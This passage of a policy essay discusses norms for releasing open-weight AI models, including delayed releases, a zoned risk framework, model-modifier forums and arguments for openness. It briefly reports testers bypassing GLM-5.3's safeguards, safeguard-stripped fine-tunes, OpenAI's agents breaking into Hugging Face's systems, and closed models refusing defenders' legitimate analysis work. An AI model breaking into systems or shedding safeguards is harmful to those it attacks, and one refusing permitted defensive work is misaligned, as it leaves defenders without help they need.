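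| Model | What the developer did | Stated reason | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Released it in stages over nine months | Fake news and spam | Others copied the full model before OpenAI released it |
| gpt-oss, 2025 | Postponed it for several weeks | More safety tests | OpenAI judged the added risk small and released it |
| GLM-5.3, 2026 | Held back the weights for two weeks | Hacking ability | Outside testers easily got around the safeguards |

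A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, knew of no Chinese developer that had previously given a public safety justification for a delay, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Concordia is not neutral, since it later wrote the risk management framework with Z.ai. Even an imperfect public justification makes it easier to ask the next developer for one.

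The delay did little to make the weights themselves safer. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, bypassed the safeguards in 64–100% of attempts using simple techniques. The two weeks could still help partners find and fix flaws in other software. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary precautions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

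The framework from Z.ai and Concordia, published in November 2026, is more demanding than what Z.ai asked for in August. It sorts models into three zones. A developer can release a green model in full, should limit a yellow one to staged or approved access, and should suspend the release of a red one. Developers should also judge a model by what a skilled attacker could make it do after fine-tuning, and set their limits lower than they would for a hosted model. But each developer would apply the framework to itself, and the framework doesn't define exactly how much risk moves a model from one zone to the next.

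Developers also withhold weights for commercial reasons. Alibaba, for example, has kept some of its strongest Qwen models closed while releasing others. Chappidi and Singh (2026) found in *To Build or Not to Build* that organisations often abandon AI systems because of cost, technical problems or changed priorities. Withholding a model is therefore evidence of a safety norm only if the developer gives a safety reason and, for that reason, forgoes a profitable release.

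### Norms among trainers and among modifiers

The conditions that helped norms hold among amateur biologists apply much better to the organisations that train leading models than to the people who modify them:

| Condition | Organisations that train leading models | People who modify and share models |
|---|---|---|
| Members know one another | Mostly, because there are few of them | Rarely, because there are many and they often use pseudonyms |
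| Others can see their conduct | Releases are public, but tests often aren't | Uploads are public, but private use isn't |
| Standing matters | With customers, staff and governments | With other users, who praise useful releases |
| Newcomers learn the rules | From published frameworks and workshops | From guides that teach them to run and adapt models |

A norm of careful testing seems achievable among the developers that train these models. Their staff meet at conferences, and Concordia held workshops on open-weight risks in Paris and Shanghai in 2026. But governments and customers often reward release, which is a harder problem. A developer that holds back a model can lose users to a competitor that releases one. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to "encourage open-source", though he also warned about the speed of AI development, according to The Wire China (2026).

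People who modify models also have strong norms, but these mostly favour sharing. When a forum member lacked the resources to train larger versions of a model, others donated computing power and published the results. Lee and colleagues found little concern about misuse in the discussions they studied. Members argued that bad actors would exist whatever models were available, and that restrictions would push people towards less trustworthy sources.

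The forum is also too loose a community to discipline anyone. It had more than 61,000 commenters in less than two years, and the typical person in the researchers' sample commented only once. Even near-universal compliance would not be enough. If people upload 200 modified versions of Qwen a day and only one in a thousand removes safeguards from a dangerous model, a new unsafe version appears every five days on average. Anyone can then download it, including people who lack the skill to make it themselves.

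Norms could do more to prevent accidents. Tse and colleagues point out that ordinary fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards. Forum members already challenge exaggerated test results and ask for better evaluations, so they might come to expect a safety test with each modified model. As in amateur biology, this would help careless people avoid causing harm but wouldn't stop those who intend to.

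### Openness as a norm worth defending

Many researchers and companies think openness itself is the norm to protect. Their best recent example is Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. According to Coin Center's *America Should Out-Open China*, the company had first tried closed models, but they refused to process the malicious commands. Defenders under attack can't wait for a provider to approve an exception.

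Attackers can use the same models just as privately. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects criminals to start selling hosted access to near-leading open models, so even unskilled attackers won't have to run the models themselves. He also criticises the decision to keep Anthropic's strongest model from most defenders. Providers could solve part of the problem in the Hugging Face example by approving security teams before an emergency, but that would still leave out small organisations that nobody had thought to approve.

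The open letter compares open weights with open-source software, which many people can inspect and repair, but the comparison holds only in part. Outside researchers can study weights in ways that a hosted model doesn't allow, but they can't read billions of numbers as a programmer reads code. A company can fix its hosted model for every user at once, while a corrected open model helps only those who download it. Amodei also doubts that wide access favours defenders in biology, where an attacker might move quickly but a vaccine takes much longer to produce and distribute.

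The economic argument for open weights is that they prevent a few companies from setting the price of AI. Critics reply that Chinese developers may be selling below cost to damage American competitors. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) calls this a trade argument and treats customers' switching to cheaper models as ordinary competition. If the complaint is about subsidies, trade law can address it without restricting open weights in general.

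Openness also limits what a government or company can do with control over AI. The White House asked OpenAI to restrict a new model to government-approved users, according to Semafor. A government that can restrict access to the best models for safety reasons can also use that power for political purposes. Downloadable weights weaken that power, but less than their supporters sometimes suggest, because few people can afford to run or retrain the largest models. Releasing weights also doesn't reveal the data and methods used to produce them, which is why Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026) calls for fully open models.

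These arguments support openness as the default for most models. Amodei accepts this for models without dangerous abilities, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the benefits of releasing such models may outweigh the added risk. The dispute is about the few most capable models, and who should decide when one is too dangerous to publish.
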